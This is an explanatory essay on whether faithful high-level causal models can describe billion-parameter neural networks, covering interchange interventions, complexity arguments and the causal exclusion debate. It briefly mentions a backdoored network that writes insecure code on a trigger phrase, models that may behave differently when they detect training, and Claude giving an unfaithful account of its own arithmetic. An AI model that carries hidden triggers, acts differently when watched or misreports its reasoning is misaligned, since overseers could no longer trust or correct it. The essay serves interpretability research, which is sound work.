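# Can faithful high-level causal models exist for systems with billions of parameters?

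## What would a high-level causal model of a neural network be?

A neural network is a program made of a very large number of simple numerical operations, which are adjusted by training rather than written by programmers. Engineers can list every operation, even for the largest language models (the networks that produce text), but nobody can tell from the list why the network gives one answer and not another. A high-level causal model would be a much smaller description of the same network, with a few variables that have names people understand, such as "these two shapes match", and a rule for how each variable depends on the others. Can a description that small be true of a network with billions of parameters, and how would anyone know?

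The question comes mostly from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks' internal mechanisms produce their behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and describe an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what researchers know about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow, and they regard it as a safety problem because behavioural tests alone can miss a model that only appears to share its developers' aims.

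### A network is already a causal model

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The weights are the network's parameters. Training sets them, and they then stay fixed for every input. The units' outputs, called activations, depend on the input.

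Published network sizes usually refer to the number of parameters, but the size of a causal model depends on the number of activations, since those vary from run to run. A language model with about 7 billion parameters might have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so each layer passes on 4,096 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. Researchers call these numbers the residual stream. Across all layers, it has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 values per token, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces about 131 million values, not counting the units inside each layer.

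A structural causal model is a pair M = (V, F), where V is a set of variables and F contains, for each variable X, a function F_X that computes X's value from the values of its direct causes. If no variable depends on itself through a loop, the model has exactly one solution for each input, found by computing each variable after its causes. An intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant, so the variable no longer depends on its usual causes. The intervention can change the values of downstream variables but not upstream ones.

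Observation without intervention can mislead. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, imagine someone throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. An observer with good enough instruments might read the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word. Researchers can similarly train a classifier to read a fact from a network's activations, but the network may not use that fact to compute its output. On the interventionist view of causation, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while every other variable stays fixed.

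A neural network already meets the definition of a structural causal model. Its activations are the variables, and the equations of its layers, with the trained parameters filled in, are the functions. Researchers have complete access to this low-level model. They can rerun the network on the same sentence with one activation changed, as often as their computing budget allows. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask what would remain to explain about the mind if scientists could record and alter neural activity at will. Researchers can already record and alter activity in artificial networks this way. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, contrast these networks with weather, brains and economies, where nobody can measure or adjust the small-scale variables so precisely.

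Complete access to a neural network's components has not been enough to understand it. A post from the Stanford AI Lab calls this "something of a paradox" because the causal relations between all the components are known, yet tracing them does not show whether the network treats groups fairly or is safe to deploy. Millière and Buckner call a complete mathematical description, on its own, useless for explaining what a language model does in a specific context. That is slightly too strong, since anyone with the full description can find the effect of any change to the network by making the change and running it. But the description offers no way to predict the result beforehand, which a high-level model is supposed to provide.

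### The hierarchical equality task

The standard small example in this field is the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of objects, and a pair matches if its two objects are the same. The answer is true if both pairs match or neither does, and false otherwise. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) give true, while (A, B, C, C) gives false.

The psychologist David Premack introduced a version of the task in 1983, and it became a test of abstract reasoning in children and animals. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, but pigeons have not. Some cognitive scientists argued that standard neural networks could not learn even simple sameness in a general way. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues found in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) that they could, even when tested on objects that had not appeared in training. *The Non-Linear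 Representation Dilemma* (2025) still uses the task, with each object given as a list of four numbers, so the network receives 16 numbers.

An obvious way to solve the task is to check whether the first pair matches, check whether the second pair matches, and then check whether those two results match. As a structural causal model, this procedure has four input variables, two intermediate variables that record whether each pair matches, and one output variable. The same function computes both intermediate variables and the output, returning true when its two inputs are equal.

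Geiger, Harding and Icard compare this high-level model with a network of thirteen units whose weights they chose by hand. The network has four inputs, each 0 or 1, followed by two hidden layers of four units each and one output unit. Two units in the first hidden layer compare the first pair of objects by computing ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both units are 0 if the objects match, and exactly one is 1 if they differ, so "these two units are equal" stands for "the first pair is alike". The other two units in that layer do the same for the second pair. The alignment map is the function that specifies which activations stand for which high-level variable. Here it leaves out the second hidden layer, so those four units are unmapped variables. The output unit is 0 for true and positive for false.

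An interchange intervention tests whether the network uses its first two hidden units as the high-level model uses its first-pair variable. It needs two inputs, for example a base (0, 0, 0, 1) and a source (1, 0, 0, 0). When the high-level model runs on the source, its first-pair variable is "different". We then run the model on the base, but set that variable to "different" before computing the rest. Both pairs now count as different, so the answer changes from false to true. The matching operation on the network copies the activations of the first two hidden units from the source run into the base run.

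| Run | Input | First-pair units | Second-pair units | Network's output | High-level model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | above zero (false) | false |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | above zero (false) | false |
| Base, with first-pair units from the source | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | zero (true) | true |

The evidence is in the last row. The high-level model predicts that the network will output True, and it does, even though True is the wrong answer to the base input and nothing in the network's ordinary behaviour would suggest it.

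One agreement proves little. For a version of the task with three shapes, *Causal Abstraction* counts 81 possible inputs, 81² = 6,561 combinations of base and source for each intermediate variable, and 81³ = 531,441 combinations when the two intermediate variables take their values from separate sources. Geiger and colleagues verified in code that their hand-built network agrees with the high-level model in every case. A language model has far too many possible inputs to check every case, so researchers test a sample.

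Correct answers alone can't show which high-level model a network implements, because several models solve the task. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) considers two alternatives to the model with two intermediate variables. One represents only whether the first pair matches and leaves the second pair to the final step. The other has a single intermediate variable for the identity of the first object. Both are right on every input. The paper describes training a small network on the task, without choosing its weights, and looking for each high-level model inside it. In the best case, the network behaved as the two-variable model predicts under every interchange intervention tested. It behaved as the first-object model predicts about half the time, which is chance. Finding the match required letting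 a variable correspond to a combination of many units, because no distinct group of units played the part that the hand-built network gives to its first two units.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two easily confused qualities of explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. In their example, a judge sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasoning the program never used, which Jacovi and Goldberg think may be the worst case. Reading the explanation carefully wouldn't reveal the problem, because anyone who could tell by reading it whether it matched the model's workings would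 already understand the model and not need the explanation.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's language model Claude adds 36 and 59. One path inside the network estimates the sum, another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That method is a correct way to add, but it is an unfaithful account of what happened inside Claude.

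A high-level causal model can fail in the same way. A model made of three "same?" gates seems to explain any network that gets the equality task right, including networks that work quite differently. A high-level model is faithful when it correctly predicts how the network will respond to interventions. Anthropic's researchers tested Claude this way with a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the activations that seemed to represent Texas with ones that seemed to represent California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. We would have no reason to expect that change if Claude had memorised the answer.

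The agreement may hold in every case or only in most. A high-level model can leave out detail and still match the network in every case, as long as the missing detail doesn't affect anything the high-level model predicts. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful interpretation, which they call a "unicorn". They argue that an interpretation loses information because it simplifies, so it must depart from the model's real reasoning on some inputs. The thirteen-unit network is a counterexample. When the first two objects differ, its high-level model does not record which of them was the 1. But the next layer uses only the sum of the two first-pair units, so that detail has no effect on anything later, and the high-level model is just as accurate without it.

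Large trained networks may rarely ignore detail this completely. Geiger and colleagues expect perfect matches to be unlikely for networks that learn complex real-world tasks. For those networks, researchers accept approximate faithfulness and report a score, most often the share of interchange interventions on which the network and the high-level model agree.

### Existence, discovery and coverage

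People who ask whether a large network has a faithful high-level model may be asking any of three questions, and evidence on one is often mistaken for evidence on another.

A high-level causal model of a network exists if some small causal model, under some acceptable alignment map, agrees with the network under intervention. It can exist even if nobody has thought of it. Anyone who says networks of this size are too complex for high-level causal models is claiming that none exists, and many failed searches would not prove that claim.

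To find a high-level model, researchers usually guess one and then test whether the network implements it. Even when the guess is good, the number of possible alignments is astronomically large, according to the Stanford AI Lab post, because any part of the network's internal state, or any set of parts, might play the role of a given variable. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) removes the need for the guess in one setting by proving that an existing algorithm can recover a causal abstraction from the low-level system alone. The proof applies to systems whose causal graphs have a low-rank structure (roughly, a few shared factors carry the influence), which a given language model may or may not have.

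Coverage is how much of the network's behaviour the high-level model accounts for. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to evaluate the formula "(a and b) or c". They found a place in the network that seemed to hold the final answer, and interchange interventions there had the predicted effect about 78% of the time. Whenever a and b are not both true, the answer is the value of c, so activations that track only c can appear to encode the full answer. Interchanges among inputs of that kind nearly always worked, and the failures came from interchanges between those inputs and the rest. The average score shows that the high-level model was fairly good overall, but not which inputs it can be trusted on.

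The same problem is much larger in a commercial language model. Anthropic reports that its method captures only a fraction of Claude's computation even on short, simple prompts, and that people need a few hours to understand what it finds on a prompt of a few dozen words. Even an exact model of how Claude adds two-digit numbers would leave nearly all of the network's behaviour unexplained.

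## Does complexity at the level of units rule out a causal explanation?

Nobody disputes that large networks are complex. Some critics of interpretability conclude from this that such a network has too many interacting parts for any small causal model to be true of it, and that researchers are probably looking for something that does not exist.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) give the longest version of the argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. A large network is a complex system, with a huge number of components joined by weak, nonlinear connections. Complex systems have properties that smaller collections of the same parts lack, so scientists cannot easily reduce them to simple mechanisms. Developers can't remove the complexity, because it makes the networks powerful. People struggle to explain their own decisions, and the most advanced models are now about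 as complex as people. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that nobody is likely to spell out a model's reasoning step by step, and that researchers only assume there are reasoning steps a human could grasp.

Their article contains three separate claims, and a reader could accept any one of them and reject the others:

- The detailed causal story is too long for a person to grasp.
- No short description can match a model whose weights fill terabytes.
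- Any short description leaves out the rare cases that matter most for safety.

### A causal story too long to read

Hendrycks and Hiscott imagine asking a driver why she chose one parking space over the next. There may be an obvious reason, such as a shady tree, but often there are only countless small influences that she never noticed. We can estimate how long a full explanation would be for a neural network. The 7-billion-parameter language model described earlier produces about 131 million residual-stream values for a single prompt of 1,000 tokens. Reading them at one per second, without stopping, would take more than four years.

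Nobody will understand a large network by following its individual units, but users of a high-level model don't have to, because the model is meant to replace the unit-by-unit explanation. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves note that meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracing molecules.

A forum post, *The limited upside of interpretability*, gives a different reason for pessimism. A system is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can predict its future state without working through the steps that lead to it. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in millions of years without computing every moment in between. Ecologists often can't do this for an ecosystem, where species interact in complicated ways and create new niches. The post argues that an advanced AI system acting in the world will probably resemble the ecosystem, so the most efficient way to predict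 its behaviour will be to run it in its actual environment. Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, also connects machine learning to computational irreducibility.

Irreducibility limits how far ahead anyone can predict, but a small causal model can still be true. For example, a computer processor has an exact high-level description that specifies what each instruction does to a few stored numbers and is far smaller than the wiring diagram. Even with this description, the only way to learn the result of many programs is to carry out their instructions one by one.

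According to the post, coarse-grained models can make reliable predictions about irreducible systems, but those predictions will probably be narrow. One commenter replied that narrow predictions could be enough. Nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, a game-playing program, without running it, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Researchers might similarly find a computation inside an AI system that checks whether the system is still in training, change the result, and see whether the system then behaves differently. The commenter called this example unrealistically optimistic, but saw nothing in the post's argument to rule it out.

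### How many functions have a short description?

The weights of today's advanced models take up terabytes. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could distil such a model's behaviour into less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. They suggest that if someone could, the model itself could probably be made far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who made a similar point in 2018 about programs that recognise pedestrians in images. Hinton said that if simple rules for the task existed, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago".

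A count supports them. Take all the functions that receive 20 binary inputs and return 0 or 1. A truth table for one of these functions has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows with one output bit in each, so it takes 1,048,576 bits to write down. Every different table is a different function, which makes 2^1,048,576 functions in all. One kilobyte is 8,192 bits, and fewer than 2^8,193 texts are that long or shorter. In any fixed language, a text describes at most one function. The share of functions that have a one-kilobyte description is therefore less than

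2^8,193 / 2^1,048,576 = 1 / 2^1,040,383.

Written as a decimal, that number has more than 313,000 zeros after the point. Allowing longer texts hardly helps, since fewer than one function in a thousand has a description even 11 bits shorter than its truth table. Allowing mistakes doesn't help much either. If a description only has to give the right output for three-quarters of the inputs, one-kilobyte texts still cover fewer than one function in 2^180,000, by a standard bound on runs of coin flips.

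*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses the same kind of count and also proves a more general limit. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Rao proves that if K(g) for an explanation g is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, g and f must differ on at least one input. If g agreed with f everywhere, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

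This theorem applies to a network's Kolmogorov complexity, which may be much smaller than its file of weights. The file is one way to specify the network's function, so it sets only an upper limit on the length of the shortest program. In the hierarchical equality task from the previous section, if each of the four objects is written as five binary digits, the function has 20 binary inputs and its truth table takes 1,048,576 bits. Yet "true if both pairs match or neither does" describes the function completely. The same sentence would describe all the answers of a billion-parameter network trained to do this task perfectly.

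Hinton's remark has a different weakness, which is easier to see in a recent restatement. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, offers a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a set of human-readable rules completely describes what a large language model does on every input.
2. That set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s that applied if-then rules gathered from human experts.
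3. Expert systems have proved strictly weaker than language models.
4. So no such set of rules can exist.

The third step relies on the failure of the expert systems people wrote. That failure shows that experts could not state all the rules behind their skills, but someone might still extract such rules from a network that has learned the skill. Likewise, programmers' failure to think of simple rules for spotting pedestrians is some evidence, but not proof, that none exist.

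Cheng replies that the obstacle is structural. In a skilled task such as carving an ox, the best angle for the wrist depends on the position of the blade, which depends on the force just applied, and so on. Cheng thinks no set of discrete rules can capture quantities that vary continuously and depend on one another in this way. But a structural causal model can use continuous variables and equations. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives the example of an ideal pendulum, whose position at every moment follows from one equation and its starting conditions. Cheng also says a language model's parameters all influence one another at once, with no clear causal chain. However, the parameters stay fixed while the model runs, and each layer's activations depend only on what came before. Cheng still values interpretability research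 and partial explanations, for both science and safety.

### Are trained networks typical functions?

The count gives every function equal weight, but training does not select functions at random. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) describes an experiment with a small network that has seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one binary output. The researchers set the weights at random many times and recorded which function the network computed each time. There are 2¹²⁸ functions of seven binary inputs, or about 3 × 10³⁸, so functions picked uniformly at random would almost never repeat. The random networks did produce some functions repeatedly, and the more frequent functions tended to be simpler, for example by having shorter expressions in Boolean logic.

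Some of this simplicity is uninteresting, because a function that gives the same answer to nearly every input is easy to describe but does very little. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) discusses evidence that perceptrons, the simplest neural networks, favour such functions. However, the preference for simplicity also appears among functions that give each answer equally often, and it holds across a wide range of starting weights.

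Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, extend the point to real data and language models. Almost all datasets drawn uniformly at random are highly complex, but data from real problems tends to be much more regular. In their experiments, language models were more likely to generate simple sequences than complex ones, and so were untrained models with random weights.

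So we can't infer from the number of parameters that a trained network lacks a short description. But these results don't show that a large language model has one. A function can be much simpler than a random function and still have no short description, and language models store a lot of information that can't be derived from general rules. If a model has learned a million unrelated facts, any description that reproduces its answers must be long enough to contain those facts. Hendrycks and Hiscott are almost certainly right that no paragraph could capture everything a large language model does.

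A network whose answers follow a simple rule may still produce them in a complicated way, for instance by storing the answers for thousands of separate cases. Results about the simplicity of functions therefore don't show whether a simple causal model matches how the network works internally.

### Does the model have to reproduce everything?

A high-level causal model only has to be right about the variables it contains. Suppose researchers want to know how a language model determines whether two names in a prompt are the same. Their causal model must predict the result of that comparison and how it changes when they intervene on the causal model's variables. It doesn't have to predict the wording of the reply or how the network answers questions about chemistry. Its size therefore depends on the complexity of this one comparison, which may be much simpler than the whole network.

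Rao's results allow an explanation to be much simpler if it has to be accurate only for a limited region of inputs rather than for every input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the right level of detail depends on the explanation's purpose. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." Someone who wants to guarantee that a critical system is safe needs more precision than someone who wants to steer a model roughly.

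But a high-level model that covers less also reveals less, and it may miss the rare cases that concern Hendrycks and Hiscott. They accept that researchers can compress a model considerably by identifying its main features, but they think much of a network's complexity exists to handle unusual situations where no simple rule gives the right answer, which are often where accidents happen. They also quote Bob Rehder of New York University, who warns that looking for explanations can lead learners to focus on general patterns and miss exceptions. Even a causal model that was right about 99.99% of prompts would be wrong about 10,000 in every 100 million.

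This is a serious objection to relying on an average score, but rare behaviour is not always hard to describe. Suppose someone trains a network to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a particular phrase. The phrase may almost never appear, but one line is enough to describe how the network responds to it. A short causal model could include that line and leave out far more common details, such as the network's choice between two synonyms. The danger comes from rare cases that nobody thought to include, especially because ordinary testing needs a very large number of prompts to detect rare errors. Researchers would face this difficulty even if an exact high-level model existed.

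### A chip that neuroscientists could not explain

People often take failed attempts to explain a complex system as evidence that it has no simple explanation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502 processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 switching transistors, so the chip could be simulated exactly. Jonas and Kording could record the state of every transistor and change any of them, as interpretability researchers can with the units of a neural network.

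The chip has a high-level description that many computer science students learn. The chip repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out. Some instructions make an arithmetic unit add numbers held in registers, which each store a few digits. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours", and examined it with standard methods for studying brains.

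| Method | Result | How the chip really works |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one transistor at a time | 1,560 transistors were necessary for all three games, and 186 for only one game | No transistor specialises in a game; each helps with simple operations such as addition |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors tracked brightness closely | The five transistors shown as examples have no direct role in setting brightness |
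| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that resembled brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether past activity in one region helps predict activity in another | Some correct links, but no influence of the accumulator (a register) on the other registers in *Pitfall* | The accumulator does affect the other registers |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | These signals are real, but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

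The methods found real structure in the data, but they did not recover the processor organisation that students learn. Jonas and Kording blamed the methods rather than the chip. They suggested that better theories would have helped, because researchers who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. They had only observed the chip starting up games, and they thought that controlling exactly which program it ran would also have helped, by letting each experiment isolate one operation.

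The study is good evidence that a system can have an exact high-level description even when detailed measurements and thousands of interventions fail to reveal it. Those interventions disabled transistors, and disabling a transistor does not correspond to changing any high-level variable. If Jonas and Kording had known where a register was, they could have performed an interchange intervention by copying its contents from one run into another, and correctly predicted the effect from the chip's instruction manual.

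We cannot infer from the study whether neural networks have high-level descriptions of this kind. A small team designed the 6502 around registers and adders, so the chip was certain to have such a description. Nobody designs the internal organisation of a language model, and training may not produce one as orderly as the chip's.

Hendrycks and Hiscott rely partly on a similar record of failures in interpretability. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished on a different dataset. Work on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla took months and explained only part of how it does one task. In March 2025, Google DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Sparse autoencoders try to break a model's activations into a small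 number of meaningful features. These failures justify doubts about the methods, and perhaps about how much money to spend on them. They are weaker evidence that there is nothing to find, because attempts to understand the 6502 with such methods would have produced a similar record.

### High-level description without circuits

Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to start with high-level descriptions, much as psychologists study people without measuring every neuron. They recommend representation engineering, which takes patterns of activity across many neurons as its basic units. Researchers look for a pattern linked to a quality such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it to change how the model behaves. Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. They take this as a sign that the organisation of the components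 matters more than any single component.

This approach resembles high-level causal modelling. In the trained equality network that Geiger and colleagues studied, each high-level variable also corresponded to a combination of many units. Strengthening a pattern to see what happens is also an intervention. But a causal model must specify how its variables depend on one another, and someone can make a network more honest by strengthening a pattern without knowing what normally produces it or how it affects the answer.

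The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a network's reasoning breaks down into steps that people could follow. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that it does, though they expect high-level patterns to be useful for predicting and controlling the network. Supporters of causal modelling expect at least some of its behaviour to break down in this way. The two sides also disagree about whether the search for such steps deserves much funding.

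Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers the claim that explanations of complex systems must become too complex to use. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. They should be much easier to understand than living things, and complexity has not discouraged biologists. He accepts that current methods may fail, but is optimistic that researchers will find better ones.

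Potts's reply is a good reason to keep looking for high-level models, but it does little to show that they exist. People design a network's architecture, but training determines its weights, so it is only half true that people built it. Complete access also did not help Jonas and Kording much. *The limited upside of interpretability* similarly predicts that easier access to a network's internal data will speed up progress only moderately. Potts says he can't yet name a clear case in which interpretability has made AI safer.

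*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) restates the sceptical view more cautiously. Physicists and biologists can usually assign a question to one level, such as atoms or cells, but deep learning researchers often cannot tell whether to explain a behaviour by individual neurons, interactions between layers, the training data or some mixture. Nguyen concludes that there may be no succinct description that humans can understand. The paper does not prove this, and particular behaviours could have short descriptions even if it is true.

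The optimistic view is also unproven. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists as a working assumption of mechanistic interpretability that some human-understandable description exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call their version of this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its weak form holds that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, though Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave defining that class to later work. The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts" that nobody could translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if the principle is true, but they offer no arguments that it is.

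*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) uses the principle to justify searching for short descriptions of networks. It adds a mathematical result that deep networks of moderate size can approximate compositionally sparse functions, which are built by combining simpler functions that each depend on only a few inputs. This makes it more plausible that a successful network has parts people could study separately, but it only establishes what a network could compute. Training might still produce a network that reaches the same answers through other calculations that are hard to separate.

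## If the units do all the causing, what is left for high-level variables to cause?

Philosophers have raised another objection that, unlike the worry about complexity, would apply as much to the thirteen-unit equality network as to a language model. The activations in each layer determine those in the next, and eventually the output. The objection is that if the units do all the causing, a high-level variable such as "the first pair matches" has nothing left to cause, and any causal model that gives it a role is false.

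The objection comes from the philosophy of mind. Jaegwon Kim used it against the view that mental states cause behaviour without being identical to brain states. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, set out a simplified version of his argument. Applied to a neural network, it runs as follows:

1. The network's low-level state is sufficient for its output.
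2. The low-level state fixes the high-level state. The two are still distinct, because other low-level states would give the same high-level state.
3. Effects do not systematically have two causes. If a low-level state is sufficient for an effect, no distinct high-level state that it fixes also causes that effect.
4. So the high-level state does not cause the output.

The third premise is known as the exclusion principle. Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* shows its appeal with a scene from a Ray Bradbury novel, in which a boy "conducts" his town at dawn. As he points and shouts, windows light up, the courthouse clock booms and the sun rises. The clock's cogwheels already guarantee the boom, so the boy's shouting contributes nothing to it. But physical events in his body also guarantee that his finger will move when he decides to point, so by the same principle, his decision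 contributes nothing to the movement.

The first two premises are true of neural networks, so any reply has to address the third. Two separate causes of one effect would usually be a coincidence, like two members of a firing squad hitting the victim at once. List and Menzies point out that the two shots are independent, so we can ask whether the victim would have died if only one had been fired. We can't ask this about a high-level variable and the units that stand for it. For example, if the first two units of the equality network are set to 1 and 0, the first pair can't count as alike.

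The principle may also rule out the units as causes. An activation is a number, and different chips can store the same number in different physical ways. The physical state of the chip fixes the activation and is sufficient for whatever the chip does next, so the principle would leave the units with no causal role. Anyone who says that the units do all the causing therefore already accepts causes above the lowest level.

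### The pigeon and the thermostat

Yablo's best-known example is a pigeon trained to peck at red targets of any shade, and at nothing else. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. The target's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, and anything scarlet is red, so the exclusion principle implies that its redness did not cause the peck. That seems wrong, because she would have pecked at a crimson target too.

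Yablo says that one possible cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened with the first and without the second. Here, red screens off scarlet. He proposes that causes should be proportional to their effects, which means that they include everything the effect needed and nothing more. List and Menzies turn this into two conditions. The presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if:

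- G is present in every relevantly similar situation where F is present; and
- G is absent in every relevantly similar situation where F is absent.

Suppose a drug cures patients at any dose of 150 mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150 mg. "A dose above 50 mg" fails the first condition, because 100 mg would not have worked. "A dose of exactly 150 mg" fails the second, because 200 mg would also have worked. "At least 150 mg" meets both conditions.

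*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that reads 20°C. In theory, someone who knew the state of every particle in the room could predict the reading. The room's temperature was necessary for that reading, but the exact arrangement of particles was not, since many others would have produced the same reading. Hoel also argues that high-level descriptions can make causal contributions of their own, which is a stronger claim than the reply to Kim needs.

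*Crimson brain, red mind* objects that mental states are not related to brain states as red is to scarlet. For example, two shades of red exclude each other, which the paper argues is not true of physical states. The objection matters less for neural networks because List and Menzies's conditions only require that the low-level state fix the high-level one, and an alignment map guarantees this.

### When a high-level cause excludes a low-level one

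List and Menzies then ask whether a high-level state M and the low-level state N that realises it can both make a difference to the same effect B. They prove that this happens exactly when three conditions hold:

1. B occurs in all the closest situations where M is present.
2. B does not occur in any of the closest situations where M is absent.
3. Among the closest situations where N is absent, B does not occur in any that still have M.

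"Closest" means most similar to the actual situation. If the first two conditions hold, M makes a difference to B. If the third holds, B would not occur if M were realised differently. When the first two hold and the third fails, B can occur without N in a close situation, so N does not make a difference to B. The high-level cause then excludes the low-level one, which is the reverse of what Kim argued.

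| Pigeon's behaviour | Does red make the difference? | Does scarlet make the difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Pecks at every shade of red; other reds are close alternatives | Yes | No |
| Pecks only at scarlet; other reds are close alternatives | No | Yes |
| Pecks only at scarlet; the closest red alternatives are all scarlet | Yes | Yes |

Which level makes the difference depends on how the particular system behaves and on which alternatives count as close, so logic alone cannot settle it. List and Menzies think people normally expect a causal claim to hold despite small changes in circumstances, including changes in how the cause is realised.

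Applied to neural networks, their result would imply that activations are not causes of outputs, which is odd because researchers change outputs by changing activations. *Explanatory Autonomy* (Woodward, 2018) avoids this problem by keeping to the interventionist view, on which a variable is a cause if at least one intervention on it changes the effect. By this standard, the target's being red and its being scarlet both cause the pigeon to peck, since painting the target blue would prevent the peck. The claim about scarlet is true but leaves out that the pigeon also pecks at other shades of red. Woodward therefore uses proportionality to choose among true causal claims, not to decide which ones are true.

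Woodward discusses a counterexample from Shapiro and Sober that supports Woodward's version of proportionality. Suppose Y depends on X by a rule that gives Y = 6 both when X = 3 and when X = 22. If causes had to be strictly proportional, X = 3 could not cause Y = 6, because X = 22 would also have produced it. *Disproportional mental causation* (Tiehen, 2011) also argues against treating mental states and their physical realisers as competing causes, because mental causes can be disproportionate to their effects.

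Kim answered that a cause must produce its effect, not merely make a difference to it. List and Menzies reply that he never explains what production is. If it only means that the cause reliably guarantees the effect, then a contraceptive pill causes a man who takes it not to get pregnant. This objection doesn't show that production is a useless idea. A network's arithmetic operates on activations, never on "the first pair matches", so in some sense only low-level states produce effects. But a high-level model predicts what will happen under interventions, and those predictions can be correct whichever meaning of "cause" we prefer.

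### How to test for conditional irrelevance

Woodward's own account of high-level explanation relies on what he calls conditional irrelevance. Low-level variables are conditionally irrelevant to an effect, given some high-level variables, if:

- interventions on the high-level variables can change the effect;
- interventions on the low-level variables can change it too; and
- once the high-level values are fixed, no further change to the low-level variables makes any difference to it.

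The last condition requires that the effect stay the same under every low-level variation consistent with the high-level value. This is a stronger requirement than that several low-level states realise the same high-level value. In a neural network, researchers can test it directly by holding the high-level value fixed, varying the activations that realise it and checking whether the output changes. Definitions of causal abstraction express the same requirement mathematically.

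The equality network of Geiger and colleagues is small enough to work through. Let a be the sum of the two first-pair units and b the sum of the two second-pair units. The network's output then simplifies to

ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)).

When the inputs are 0s and 1s, a and b are each 0 if their pair matches and 1 if it differs. The output is 0.01 (false) if exactly one pair differs, and 0 (true) otherwise.

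The network passes the test on these inputs because only the sums affect the output. For example, on the input (1, 0, 0, 0), changing the two units in the first pair from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1 leaves the output at 0.01, but setting both to 0 changes the output to 0.

The result depends on which realisations the test includes. Suppose the second pair differs, so b = 1, and we set the first-pair units to 0.001 and 0. Because these values are unequal, the alignment map counts the first pair as different too, and the high-level model predicts true. The network's output is 0.999 − 0.99 × 1.001, or about 0.008, which means false. No input made of 0s and 1s gives a unit the value 0.001, so we could reasonably exclude this case. But then we can only claim conditional irrelevance for activations that the network's own inputs produce.

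Woodward allows for such limits by accepting weaker versions of the condition that hold for almost all low-level values, or for a large range that includes the most likely ones. He thinks even the standard example from physics is imperfect, because a few exceptional arrangements of a gas's molecules would still affect its large-scale behaviour when its temperature and similar quantities are held fixed.

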